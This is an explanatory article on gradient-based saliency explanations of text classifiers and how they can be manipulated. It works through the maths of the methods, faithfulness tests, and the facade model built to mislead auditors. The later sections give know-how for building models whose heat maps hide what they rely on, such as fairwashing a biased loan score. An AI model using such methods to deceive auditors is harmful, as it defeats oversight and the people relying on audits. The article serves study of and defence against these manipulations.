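# Gradient-based saliency explanations of text classifiers and how they can be manipulated

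## How a saliency explanation is computed and what access it needs

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or toxic or non-toxic for comments. Most accurate text classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers called parameters. Nobody can tell from reading these numbers why the model assigned a particular text to a particular class. A saliency explanation is an attempt to explain the model's output for a single text. It gives each word, or piece of a word, a score called an attribution, which should reflect how much the output depends on it. The scores usually appear as a heat map of the text, with darker shading behind the words that matter more.

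Gradient-based saliency explanations compute their scores from the model's derivatives, which are also used to train it. They have a good reputation because the derivatives depend on all of the model's parameters and closely describe how it behaves on inputs near the text. That reputation is only partly deserved, because the scores can be wrong even when nobody interferes, and someone who controls the model or the text can distort them without changing the prediction.

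### From a film review to a probability

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) uses the film review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" as an example. The classifier, which labels the review positive, is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, trained further (fine-tuned) for this task. It gets from the words to the label in four steps.

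First, the software splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes. Most common words are one token each. "Midlife" is not in BERT's vocabulary, so it becomes two tokens, "mid" and "life", with the second marked as continuing a word. The full stop is also a token, and BERT adds a marker token at each end of the text, for a total of twelve.

Then the model looks up an embedding for each token, which is the vector of numbers that represents it inside the network. In the common base size of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so the review is now a table of twelve rows and 768 columns. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as two functions in sequence, one from text to embeddings and one from embeddings to outputs. All the methods below differentiate only the second function, which is smooth enough to differentiate.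 The first is not, because words are discrete and no word is infinitesimally close to "solid".

The network turns the table into one raw score per class, the logits. Suppose they come out as 2.2 for positive and −1.2 for negative (the figures are invented). The last step, the softmax function, converts logits $s_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

With these logits the positive class gets about 97%.

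### The Gradient method

If we raise one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "solid" by a tiny amount and leave everything else alone, the positive output changes slightly. The change in the output divided by the change in that number is a partial derivative, and the 768 partial derivatives for one token form the gradient with respect to that token's embedding. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all twelve tokens and takes about as much compute as a training step.

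A heat map needs one number per token, so something has to collapse 768 numbers into one. The formula that Wang, Tuyls and colleagues use multiplies the gradient by the embedding, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, drops the sign and divides by the total over all tokens:

$$a_i = \frac{|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_j|}$$

This is the Gradient method, where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the model's own prediction, which measures how far the predicted class's probability is from 1.

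Why multiply by the embedding at all? The reason comes from linear models. Shrink the review to two tokens and each embedding to a single number, $a$ and $b$, and let the score be

$$F = 2a + 0.1b \quad\text{at}\quad a = b = 1.$$

The derivatives are 2 and 0.1. Multiplying them by the inputs, which are both 1, leaves them unchanged, and they add up to 2.1. The first token's share is therefore 2/2.1, about 95%, and the second's is 0.1/2.1, about 5%. These shares are exactly right, because setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 0.1. If $a$ were 0.05 instead of 1, the derivatives would be the same, but each token would contribute 0.1 to the score and have a 50% share. The derivative measures only how sensitive the score is to an input, so it must be multiplied by the input to give that input's contribution. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues,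 2017) gives the same justification, that weight times input is the natural contribution of a feature in a linear system.

In the same small example, changing $F$ to $2a - 0.1b$ still gives shares of 95% and 5%, although the second token now lowers the score. The shares are also the same with $F = 0.002a + 0.0001b$, although the score hardly depends on either token. Normalised scores therefore show how the tokens in a text compare with one another, but not whether a token raises or lowers the score, or whether any token matters much.

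Implementations also differ in ways that a heat map does not reveal. Ivankay and colleagues add up the absolute values of the gradient and leave out the multiplication. Others take the gradient's length. There is a choice, too, of which output to differentiate: the loss, the probability or the logit. For two classes some of this washes out. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -(1-p_+)\,\nabla(s_+ - s_-),$$

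and the gradient of the probability is also a multiple of $\nabla(s_+ - s_-)$. The multiplier is the same for every token, so normalising removes it and the shares agree. The gradient of a single logit is a different vector and can give different shares. The formula also shows that at 97% confidence the raw gradients of the loss are only 3% of the gradients of the difference between the logits, which the normalised heat map again conceals.

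Readers want scores for whole words, so the scores for pieces such as "mid" and "life" have to be combined before they are displayed. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) normalises the scores first and then adds them. The start and end markers also receive scores, but software often leaves them out of the display.

### SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes a function's slope at a single point, and that point may be unrepresentative. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients therefore both average gradients over many points. The two methods use different sets of points because they address different problems.

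SmoothGrad addresses jitter. Smilkov and colleagues took an image classifier, moved an input image by an amount too small for a person to see, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel along the way. They swung sharply, although the classifier's answer never changed. Averaging over the neighbourhood should therefore be more informative than any single gradient. For $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise $\varepsilon_k$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged gradient is

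$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_i} F(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

and it takes the place of the single gradient in the attribution. For images, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of input values looked best, and more than about 50 copies brought little visible change. "Looked" is the right word, because the comparison was by eye; there was no known correct map to compare with. In text the noise goes into the embeddings, so the noisy copies of the review correspond to no sequence of words that anyone could write.

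Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the fault with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the Gradient method gives the only feature there is an attribution of zero, even though that feature is the whole reason why the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy is to start from a neutral input, the baseline $x'$, move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and collect gradients all along the path:

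$$a_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which matches the change in the function's output.

That the answer equals the change in the output is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

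$$\sum_i a_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof is that as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate equal to the gradient times $(x-x')$, summed over tokens, and integrating that rate gives the total change. For the linear score with a baseline of $a=b=0$, the attributions are 2 and 0.1 and add up to 2.1, which is $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$. SmoothGrad gives the same 95% and 5% here because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, and the three methods differ only when the model is nonlinear.

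Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, and advise comparing the two sides of the completeness equation and adding steps if they disagree. If the positive probability is 0.97 for the review and 0.50 for the baseline, the attributions should add up to 0.47, and a sum of 0.35 would mean that the approximation is too coarse. Because the attributions divide up the difference between the review's probability and the baseline's, changing the baseline changes what they explain. For text, the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no text has such embeddings, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is a natural way to represent a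 word with no importance.

Attributions can add up to the correct total even when their split between features is arbitrary. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole increase to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value throughout the path from baseline to input. Another method switches the features on one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the change each one causes, which gives each feature one half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and the paper calls a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

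### Explanations without gradients

SHAP, one of the most popular alternatives, switches features on in different orders and averages the effects. For text, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it, SHAP masks or removes some tokens, records how the output changes, and averages a token's effect over many combinations of the others. The exact calculation is infeasible beyond a few tokens, so in practice software estimates it. LIME also alters the text. It fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies and, in the words of *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), uses the coefficients "as token attributions". Occlusion, which is simpler than either, replaces one token at a time with a neutral one and records the change in probability.

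Attention weights are internal to the network and set how much each token draws on every other token at a given layer. Many people read them as importance scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues objected early that information also reaches the output by routes the weights don't capture.

### What people use the scores for

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists from companies and universities about why they use explanations. Most wanted to justify a model's outputs, to win users' trust or to comply with regulations. Several used explanations for debugging, and one named accountability. One had found them helpful for understanding why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims, a use close to that of a person who wants to know the reasons for a decision about them. The interviewees had chosen their tools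 themselves. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME, and six used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals, though the sample is small.

Saliency explanations have had their clearest successes in debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The attributions mostly fell on sensible triggers such as "how many", but the model also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, an accident of its training data. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) makes this kind of inspection routine by computing normalised absolute attributions on the same texts after each round of fine-tuning, so that a drift towards such shortcuts becomes visible during training.

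Finding bias is a more demanding use of saliency explanations. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied hate-speech classifiers on comments that mention a race, gender or religion. They replaced the group word with that of another group and measured the change in the model's probability, which is a direct measure of unfair treatment. For the better explanation methods, a high attribution on the group word went along with a large shift. With one language model, they flagged the half of 4,000 predictions in which the gradient on the group word was longest. The average shift was 5.02 in that half and 0.09 in the other. Methods that used the length of each token's gradient did considerably better than those that used the mean of its 768 or so numbers, because positive and negative values cancel in the mean.

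The same study found attributions unreliable for picking the fairest of several models. Running the swap test on a validation set worked better than any of the 16 explanation variants. An auditor can use attributions to find suspicious predictions within one model, but needs a behavioural test to compare models.

### Faithfulness

All of these uses assume that the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. People easily confuse it with plausibility, the degree to which the explanation matches what a person would have highlighted. For the film review, a heat map that is darkest on "solid" is plausible. But if the classifier actually relies on "male", the map is unfaithful, and it reassures the reader about a model they should distrust. A map that is darkest on "the" may result from a faulty method, or it may faithfully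 show what a bad model relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that cleanly separated the model's errors from those of the explanation method, so they argued from axioms instead.

The usual experiments remove words from the input. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, and it should be small. Both measures require running the model on text with missing words, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

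Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested saliency methods without needing a ground truth. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with class labels assigned at random. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance, so over thousands of texts the highest-scoring token should appear about equally often at each of the 20 positions. They measured this on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (maximally uneven). Without any tampering, the bare gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT on the strings of full stops and commas. Multiplying by the embedding lowered this to 0.37 and 0.36, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. For ModernBERT, the bare gradient favoured the very start of the text.

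Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were near zero for every method and did not reveal the problem. On a second task, finding statements of cause and effect, the same two models performed well, scoring above 0.98 out of 1. There, the position biases were mostly milder, and the bare gradient was no longer the outlier. The experiment shows that a method can introduce a pattern of its own, but not how large that pattern is in a good classifier.

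*GECOBench* tests explanation methods on texts where the informative words are known. Wilming and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell apart sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "he". On the harder version of the task, the classifiers were right 90 to 99% of the time, yet most methods put less than a quarter of their total attribution on the gendered words. Integrated Gradients did best throughout. Some of the attribution to other words may be accurate, because BERT learned associations between gender and other words in pretraining, and a faithful method would show a classifier using them.

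Methods also contradict one another. On a BERT classifier for signs of dementia in speech transcripts, *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients and SHAP often gave the same word attributions of different sizes, and sometimes of opposite signs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this is unavoidable because every method builds in assumptions, such as a baseline, a path or a rule for altering the text. They consider a heat map incomplete without its assumptions. That seems right, and it suggests asking which method, output and baseline produced a given heat map.

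### Who can compute which explanation

The methods need different kinds of access to the model. Integrated Gradients needs derivatives at points that don't correspond to any text, while LIME needs only the model's outputs for queries. Access to the parameters, and so to the gradients, is usually called white-box access. Access only to what the model returns for a query is called black-box access, a term that covers several different situations, which the table separates.

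| What the holder gets | Explanations the holder can compute |
|---|---|
| Label only | Crude deletion tests: which removals flip the label. LIME and SHAP run, but on coarse data |
| Class scores (logits or probabilities) | Occlusion, LIME and SHAP |
| Explanations | None from these alone; the holder receives whatever the provider's method produces |
| Input gradients | Scores from the gradient's size. The Gradient method needs the embeddings too; SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need gradients at altered embeddings |
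| Full parameters | All of the above, and attention weights |

A service that accepts text and returns the gradient at that text does not let its users run Integrated Gradients. The method needs gradients at points between the baseline and the review, and those points correspond to no text that users could submit. Someone who sees only class scores cannot work out the gradient by making tiny changes to the input, because words cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

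An explanation can come with a bare label, with full scores, or with no ability to query the model at all, so the table does not rank access from least to most. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) make this point in *SoK*, a systematic review of 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy models or extract private data. They argue that what someone knows about the model and what the interface discloses are separate dimensions, and that papers that say only "black-box" leave out the second. In one of the studies, the interface kept the parameters secret but returned gradients. Training a copy of a small image classifier to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when the interface returned only labels. A single gradient is enough to copy a linear model. In the two-token example, the gradient (2, 0.1) contains all of the model's parameters.

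Explanation access is a separate level of access that lets someone submit a text and receive its attributions without seeing the model's parameters. Ivankay and colleagues call their method for distorting explanations "black-box", and it doesn't use the parameters. But it needs the logits and attributions for every text it tries, and a service that returns only a label provides neither. Commercial interfaces differ considerably in what they return.

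Someone without the parameters can also train or borrow a surrogate model to use in place of the hidden one, and compute any gradient from it. These gradients describe the hidden model only to the extent that both models respond to the same words, and matching predictions do not guarantee that they do.

Less access does not always mean a worse explanation. *LIME-LLM* (2026), a variant of LIME that replaces deletions with fluent rewordings, needs only queries. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it scored 0.681 at ranking the important words, against 0.665 for Integrated Gradients with full access to the model. Access to the parameters does let its holder choose the method and repeat the calculation. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the developer has this control, while outsiders such as auditors interpret the model. Someone who receives a heat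 map in a letter or a report has even less control, because they have one explanation of one text and cannot submit another text.

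## Why gradients can change while predictions stay the same

A classifier's prediction depends on the value of a function at one point, the embedded text, while its gradient depends on how steeply the function slopes there. Two functions can have nearly the same values everywhere and still have very different slopes. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) distinguishes attacks that change only the model from attacks that change only the input. Both kinds change the explanation while keeping the prediction roughly the same.

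### A small term with a steep slope

In the two-token score $F = 2a + 0.1b$ at $a = b = 1$, the second token has a share of about 5%. Now add a fast, shallow ripple in $b$:

$$\tilde F = 2a + 0.1b + 0.01\sin(1000b)$$

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so the new score is never more than 0.01 away from the old one, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. At $b = 1$ the sine is 0.827 (with angles in radians), and the score rises by about 0.008, from 2.100 to 2.108. The derivative with respect to $b$ changes far more:

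$$\frac{\partial \tilde F}{\partial b} = 0.1 + 0.01\cdot 1000\cdot\cos(1000) = 0.1 + 5.62 = 5.72$$

The share of $b$ is now 5.72/7.72, or 74%. The factor of 1000 inside the sine multiplies the ripple's slope but not its height, so a ripple a thousand times shallower and a thousand times faster would be just as steep. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) makes the same point about the loss. Adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the derivative for each input number by $m\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

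The gradient is correct here, but it is a mistake to read a steep slope as a large contribution. The score rises at a rate of 5.72 per unit of $b$ only over a tiny distance. Raising $b$ by 0.0006 reduces the derivative to zero and changes the score by only 0.002. In general, a term that stays within $\epsilon$ of zero cannot maintain a slope of $s$ over a distance of more than $2\epsilon/s$.

Exact Integrated Gradients avoids that mistake in this example. From a zero baseline, the slopes along the path add up to the ripple's change in height, so $b$ gets $0.1 + 0.01\sin(1000) = 0.108$ out of 2.108, still about 5%. Software, however, uses a finite sum, for which Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the far end of each of a number of equal steps. With 10 steps, the number that Wang and colleagues used on text classifiers, the attribution of $b$ is

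$$0.1 + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos(100k) = 0.1 - 1.74 = -1.64.$$

The attribution of $a$ is 2 for any number of steps, so the attributions add up to 0.36, although the score changed by 2.11. Comparing the two numbers exposes the error. Other step counts give very different results:

| Steps | Attribution of $b$ | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.64 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 2.18 |
| 159 | 8.58 | 10.58 |
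| 300 | 0.09 | 2.09 |
| Exact integral | 0.11 | 2.11 |

More steps do not always help. The ripple repeats about 159 times between baseline and input, so with 159 steps every gradient comes from nearly the same part of the ripple. At 50 steps the sum is within 4% of the correct total, but the attribution of $b$ is 70% too high, because even a small error in the total can be large compared with a minor token's attribution. A trained network is probably much less jagged than this sine, since Wang and colleagues report that changing the number of steps had little effect on their results.

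SmoothGrad also averages the ripple away, but it needs many noisy copies of the input to do so. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the copies are spread across the ripple, where the slope for $b$ varies between −9.9 and 10.1. The average over 50 copies is typically off by about 1, ten times the slope of 0.1 that it should recover. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies.

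### The same function added to every logit

A model's builder can also change some gradients without changing any probability at all. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, each exponential gains the factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}e^{s_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{s_k}} = p_c$$

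However, the gradient of a single logit becomes $\nabla s_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, this gradient can be anything too. Srinivas and Fleuret, who make this argument, conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

For example, suppose the positive logit is $2a + 0.1b$ and the negative logit is 0, and we add $g = 2b - 2a$ to both. The positive logit becomes $2.1b$, so in its gradient the share of $a$ falls from 95% to zero and the share of $b$ rises from 5% to 100%. The probability of the positive class stays the same at every input, including $a = b = 1$, where it is 89%. Both logits also keep their original values at $a = b = 1$, because $g$ is zero there.

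Integrated Gradients does not protect against manipulation when it is used to explain the logit. It attributes 0 to $a$ and 2.1 to $b$, which add up to the change in the logit, so the attributions pass the completeness check.

The remedy is to differentiate something that the shared function cannot affect, such as the probability, the difference between two logits or the loss. With any number of classes, the gradient of the loss on class $c$ is

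$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\nabla s_c + \sum_k p_k\nabla s_k.$$

The shared function's contribution to the gradient of the loss is $-\nabla g + \sum_k p_k\nabla g$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. This trick therefore does not affect the Gradient method when it uses the loss, but a steep ripple in the difference between the logits can. Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, but many implementations use logits, which are not limited to that range. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes taking the derivative before the softmax as the usual convention.

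Logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because ordinary training happens to make each logit reflect how typical an input is of its class. They tested this on image classifiers by adding a training penalty that strengthened or weakened this property. Weakening it lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%, and the gradients became noisier and worse at picking out unimportant pixels. Strengthening it made the gradients more informative, although accuracy fell further, to 72%. So how informative a logit's gradient is depends partly on something other than the model's accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanations.

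### The geometry, as worked out on images

Researchers first explained these effects geometrically for image classifiers, whose inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) considers the surface formed by all inputs that give the same output, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the output stays constant. Adding the ripple to the two-token score makes its straight contour lines wavy, which is why a tiny change in $b$ changes the gradient's direction so much.

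They also proved a limit on the effect. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $d(p, p_0)$ be the shortest distance between two inputs along the surface. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p,p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ sets how abruptly the network's units switch on. With ReLU units the switch is a kink, where the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no protection. BERT's units are smooth, but so is a sine, and smoothness alone does not keep the curvature low.

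Dombrowski and colleagues altered images almost imperceptibly so that each explanation resembled that of an unrelated picture. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. The methods that failed included Integrated Gradients, which they ran with 30 steps after verifying that this was enough for the attributions to sum to roughly the expected total. Computing the explanation from a smoother version of the network (a lower $\beta$) largely restored the original heat maps, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect.

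Anders and colleagues turned from the input to the model and found a different source of freedom. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than the input has numbers. Training determines how the output changes in the directions in which the data vary, but hardly constrains it in the others, and the gradient covers both. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants as

$$0.9\cdot\text{gender} + 0.1\cdot\text{income},$$

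with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add $1000\,(0.4\cdot\text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score, which is zero for every real applicant. No decision changes. For a man with an income of 1 on the bank's scale, gradient times input now credits 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. Gender's share falls from 90% to about 0.1%. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same three numbers, and they add up to 1.0, exactly the applicant's score.

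"Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent" proves that, for any target gradient, there is a model that agrees with the original on all the data and has a gradient close to the target. If the data vary in $d$ directions and the input has $D$ numbers, the mean squared error between the gradient and the target is at most $d/D$, with both scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For small greyscale images with 784 pixels and about 30 directions, the bound is about 0.04. The theorem covers the plain gradient and gradient times input, but not Integrated Gradients. In the paper's experiments, however, image classifiers were trained so that their heat maps showed the number 42, and a single model could produce such maps under all three methods. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of three image collections.

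### From images to text

Anders and colleagues left text to future work, so this argument is an inference from their results. A text of twelve tokens is a point in a space of 12 × 768 = 9,216 dimensions. Each token's embedding must be one of the roughly 30,000 in BERT's vocabulary, so real texts are isolated points in that space. Because the data don't vary continuously in any direction, $d = 0$. The bound $d/D$ is then also zero, and a model could match the target gradient exactly at every text.

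A direct construction leads to the same conclusion. Around one text $x_t$, add the term

$$v\cdot(x - x_t)\,B(x - x_t),$$

where $v$ is any vector and $B$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at its centre and fades to zero before the next text. The term is zero at $x_t$ and at every other text, so no prediction changes, but it adds $v$ to the gradient at $x_t$. Repeating this for each text of up to a given length makes every gradient whatever the builder wants. Predictions on text, however many an auditor collects, therefore place no mathematical limit on the gradients. That such a function exists does not mean that a network of ordinary size can represent it or that training can find it, which only experiments can settle.

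The result on curvature applies less directly to text, because an attacker cannot move a word slightly along a contour and must instead replace whole tokens. Even the nearest alternative may be far away in embedding space. Over such distances, the bound of Dombrowski and colleagues may be too loose to rule anything out. It also does not show that a suitable replacement exists, so the attacker has to search for one.

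Integrated Gradients is also more vulnerable to manipulation on text than on images. With a zero baseline, every point on the path except the last lies away from any real text, so predictions on real texts do not constrain the gradients there. Those predictions don't fix the sum of the attributions either. If a builder raised the probability at the zero embedding from 0.50 to 0.97, the attributions for a review with a probability of 0.97 would add up to zero instead of 0.47, and no prediction on a real text would need to change.

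### What completeness guarantees

As the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ showed, completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Wang and colleagues hid a small network with misleading gradients inside a text classifier and found Integrated Gradients the most resilient of three methods. They explain this by implementation invariance, the property that two models with equal outputs on all inputs receive equal attributions. That explanation is incomplete. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that plain gradients also have this property, yet the manipulation worked on plain gradients. The property also applies only to models with exactly equal outputs, and the outputs of the classifier with and without the hidden network were only similar.

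Completeness suggests a better explanation, although this too is an inference. When a term is added to the score, its attributions must sum to the term's change between baseline and input, which is small if the term is small at both. If one token receives nearly all of the attribution, that token's attribution must also be small. This is why the ripple in $b$ failed against exact Integrated Gradients. A small term can produce large attributions only if positive and negative ones cancel, as income and taxes did at the bank.

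They can cancel even when the term is tiny everywhere. Replace the ripple in $b$ with one in the difference between the tokens:

$$\hat F = 2a + 0.1b + 0.01\sin\big(1000(a-b)\big)$$

On the straight path from zero to $a = b = 1$, the two inputs are always equal, so the added term stays at zero, but its slope is +10 for $a$ and −10 for $b$ throughout. Exact Integrated Gradients therefore gives 12 to $a$ and −9.9 to $b$, and a numerical approximation with any number of steps gives the same result. These values add up to 2.1, the change in the score, so the completeness check passes. The modified score never differs from the original by more than 0.01. This term works only when $a$ and $b$ are almost equal, so a builder would need other terms for other inputs. Successful attacks on image classifiers show that this difficulty can sometimes be overcome.

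A different path divides the total differently. If $a$ rises from 0 to 1 before $b$ changes, the attributions are 2.008 and 0.092, which also add up to 2.1. Sundararajan and colleagues show that every path from baseline to input satisfies completeness, but only the straight path always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that such requirements can be strict enough that only one method meets them all. But being the only method that meets them doesn't limit how much its attributions can change when the model changes slightly.

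Even when a model has not been manipulated and its attributions are computed correctly, they can also mislead a reader who wants to know what would happen if the input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy completeness and also treat inputs separately when the model does, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, no rule based on these attributions alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising an input raises the output, or whether the output responds to it at all. In the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, $x$ had an attribution of 1 at $x = 2$, but changing $x$ from there has no effect on the output unless $x$ falls below 1.

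The theorem concerns the worst case over all models of a given kind, so it does not show that the attributions are useless for a typical classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard tabular and image datasets. Their proof assumes continuous inputs, though they say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Plain gradients do answer the question correctly for an infinitesimal change, but text does not allow such changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs and observing its outputs.

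## A classifier built to give misleading gradients

The bank's tax term and the bumps around single texts prove only that misleading gradients can exist. In 2020, Wang and colleagues used BERT to show that a text classifier of ordinary size can be trained to have them without losing accuracy. Theirs is still the main demonstration on text.

Wang and colleagues' adversary is the model's own developer, so it has white-box access. Outsiders inspect the finished model, perhaps for bias, and compute heat maps from its real gradients. The researchers consider tampering with texts unrealistic when a regulator audits the decision on a particular text, presumably because the developer cannot alter that text.

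One approach is to train the classifier itself with an added reward for misleading gradients. Other researchers had already done this with image classifiers, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanation methods, lists resistance to such changes as a separate test. When Wang and colleagues tried the approach on text in preliminary experiments, it noticeably lowered accuracy, so they kept the classifier and added a second network to it.

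### Training the facade model

The second network is the facade model, a small network with large misleading gradients and almost no effect on predictions. It reads the same text as the original classifier and produces one logit per class. The combined model adds the two sets of logits:

$$\tilde f(y\mid x) = f_{\mathrm{orig}}(y\mid x) + g(y\mid x)$$

Here $g$ is the facade and $y$ a class. The prediction stays the same if the facade gives every class about the same logit. For the film review, the invented logits were 2.2 and −1.2, a difference of 3.4. A facade that on its own gives the review a 51% probability of being positive adds only 0.04 to that difference, and the combined probability stays at 97%. The label can change only for texts where the original model's top two logits were nearly equal.

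The facade's training loss has one term for the gradients and one for the predictions:

$$-\lambda_g\sum_{j\in A} a_j \;-\; \mathbb{H}\big(g(y\mid x)\big), \qquad \lambda_g = 1000$$

$A$ is the set of positions that should look important, and $a_j$ is the normalised attribution that the Gradient method gives token $j$ when applied to the facade. $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the facade's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Training lowers the loss, so it raises both the attribution on the chosen tokens and the entropy.

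Wang and colleagues tried two choices of $A$. One was the first token after the start marker, which is "a" in the film review. The other was all stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), which they took from a list in the NLTK software library.

The weight of 1000 makes the attribution term count far more than the entropy term. With two classes, entropy ranges only from 0 to 0.69, so moving an extra 0.07 percentage points of attribution onto the chosen tokens lowers the loss as much as going from complete certainty to an even split. The predictions were still uninformative. On its own, the first-token facade was right on 48.5% of two-class film-review sentences and 32.9% of examples in a three-class task, about what guessing would achieve.

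Another weakness of this loss is that, because $a_j$ is a share of the total, it rewards the facade for concentrating its gradients on the chosen tokens but not for making them large. A facade with tiny gradients, all on the first token, would get nearly the best possible loss and have no visible effect on the combined model. In practice the gradients were large enough on most tasks, though it may have helped that Wang and colleagues saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest average attribution on the chosen tokens. In the instructions for their code, they advise using the logged metrics to pick the networks to merge by hand. They selected on the same validation texts they used to report results, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

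Because the loss contains a gradient, training requires second derivatives. A network with $N$ parameters has $N^2$ of them, far too many to compute, but training needs only those that link the chosen tokens' embeddings to the parameters. There are about $|A|\times D\times N$ of these for embeddings of $D$ numbers. Training a facade took one pass through the data and less than two hours on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014.

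### Merging two networks into one

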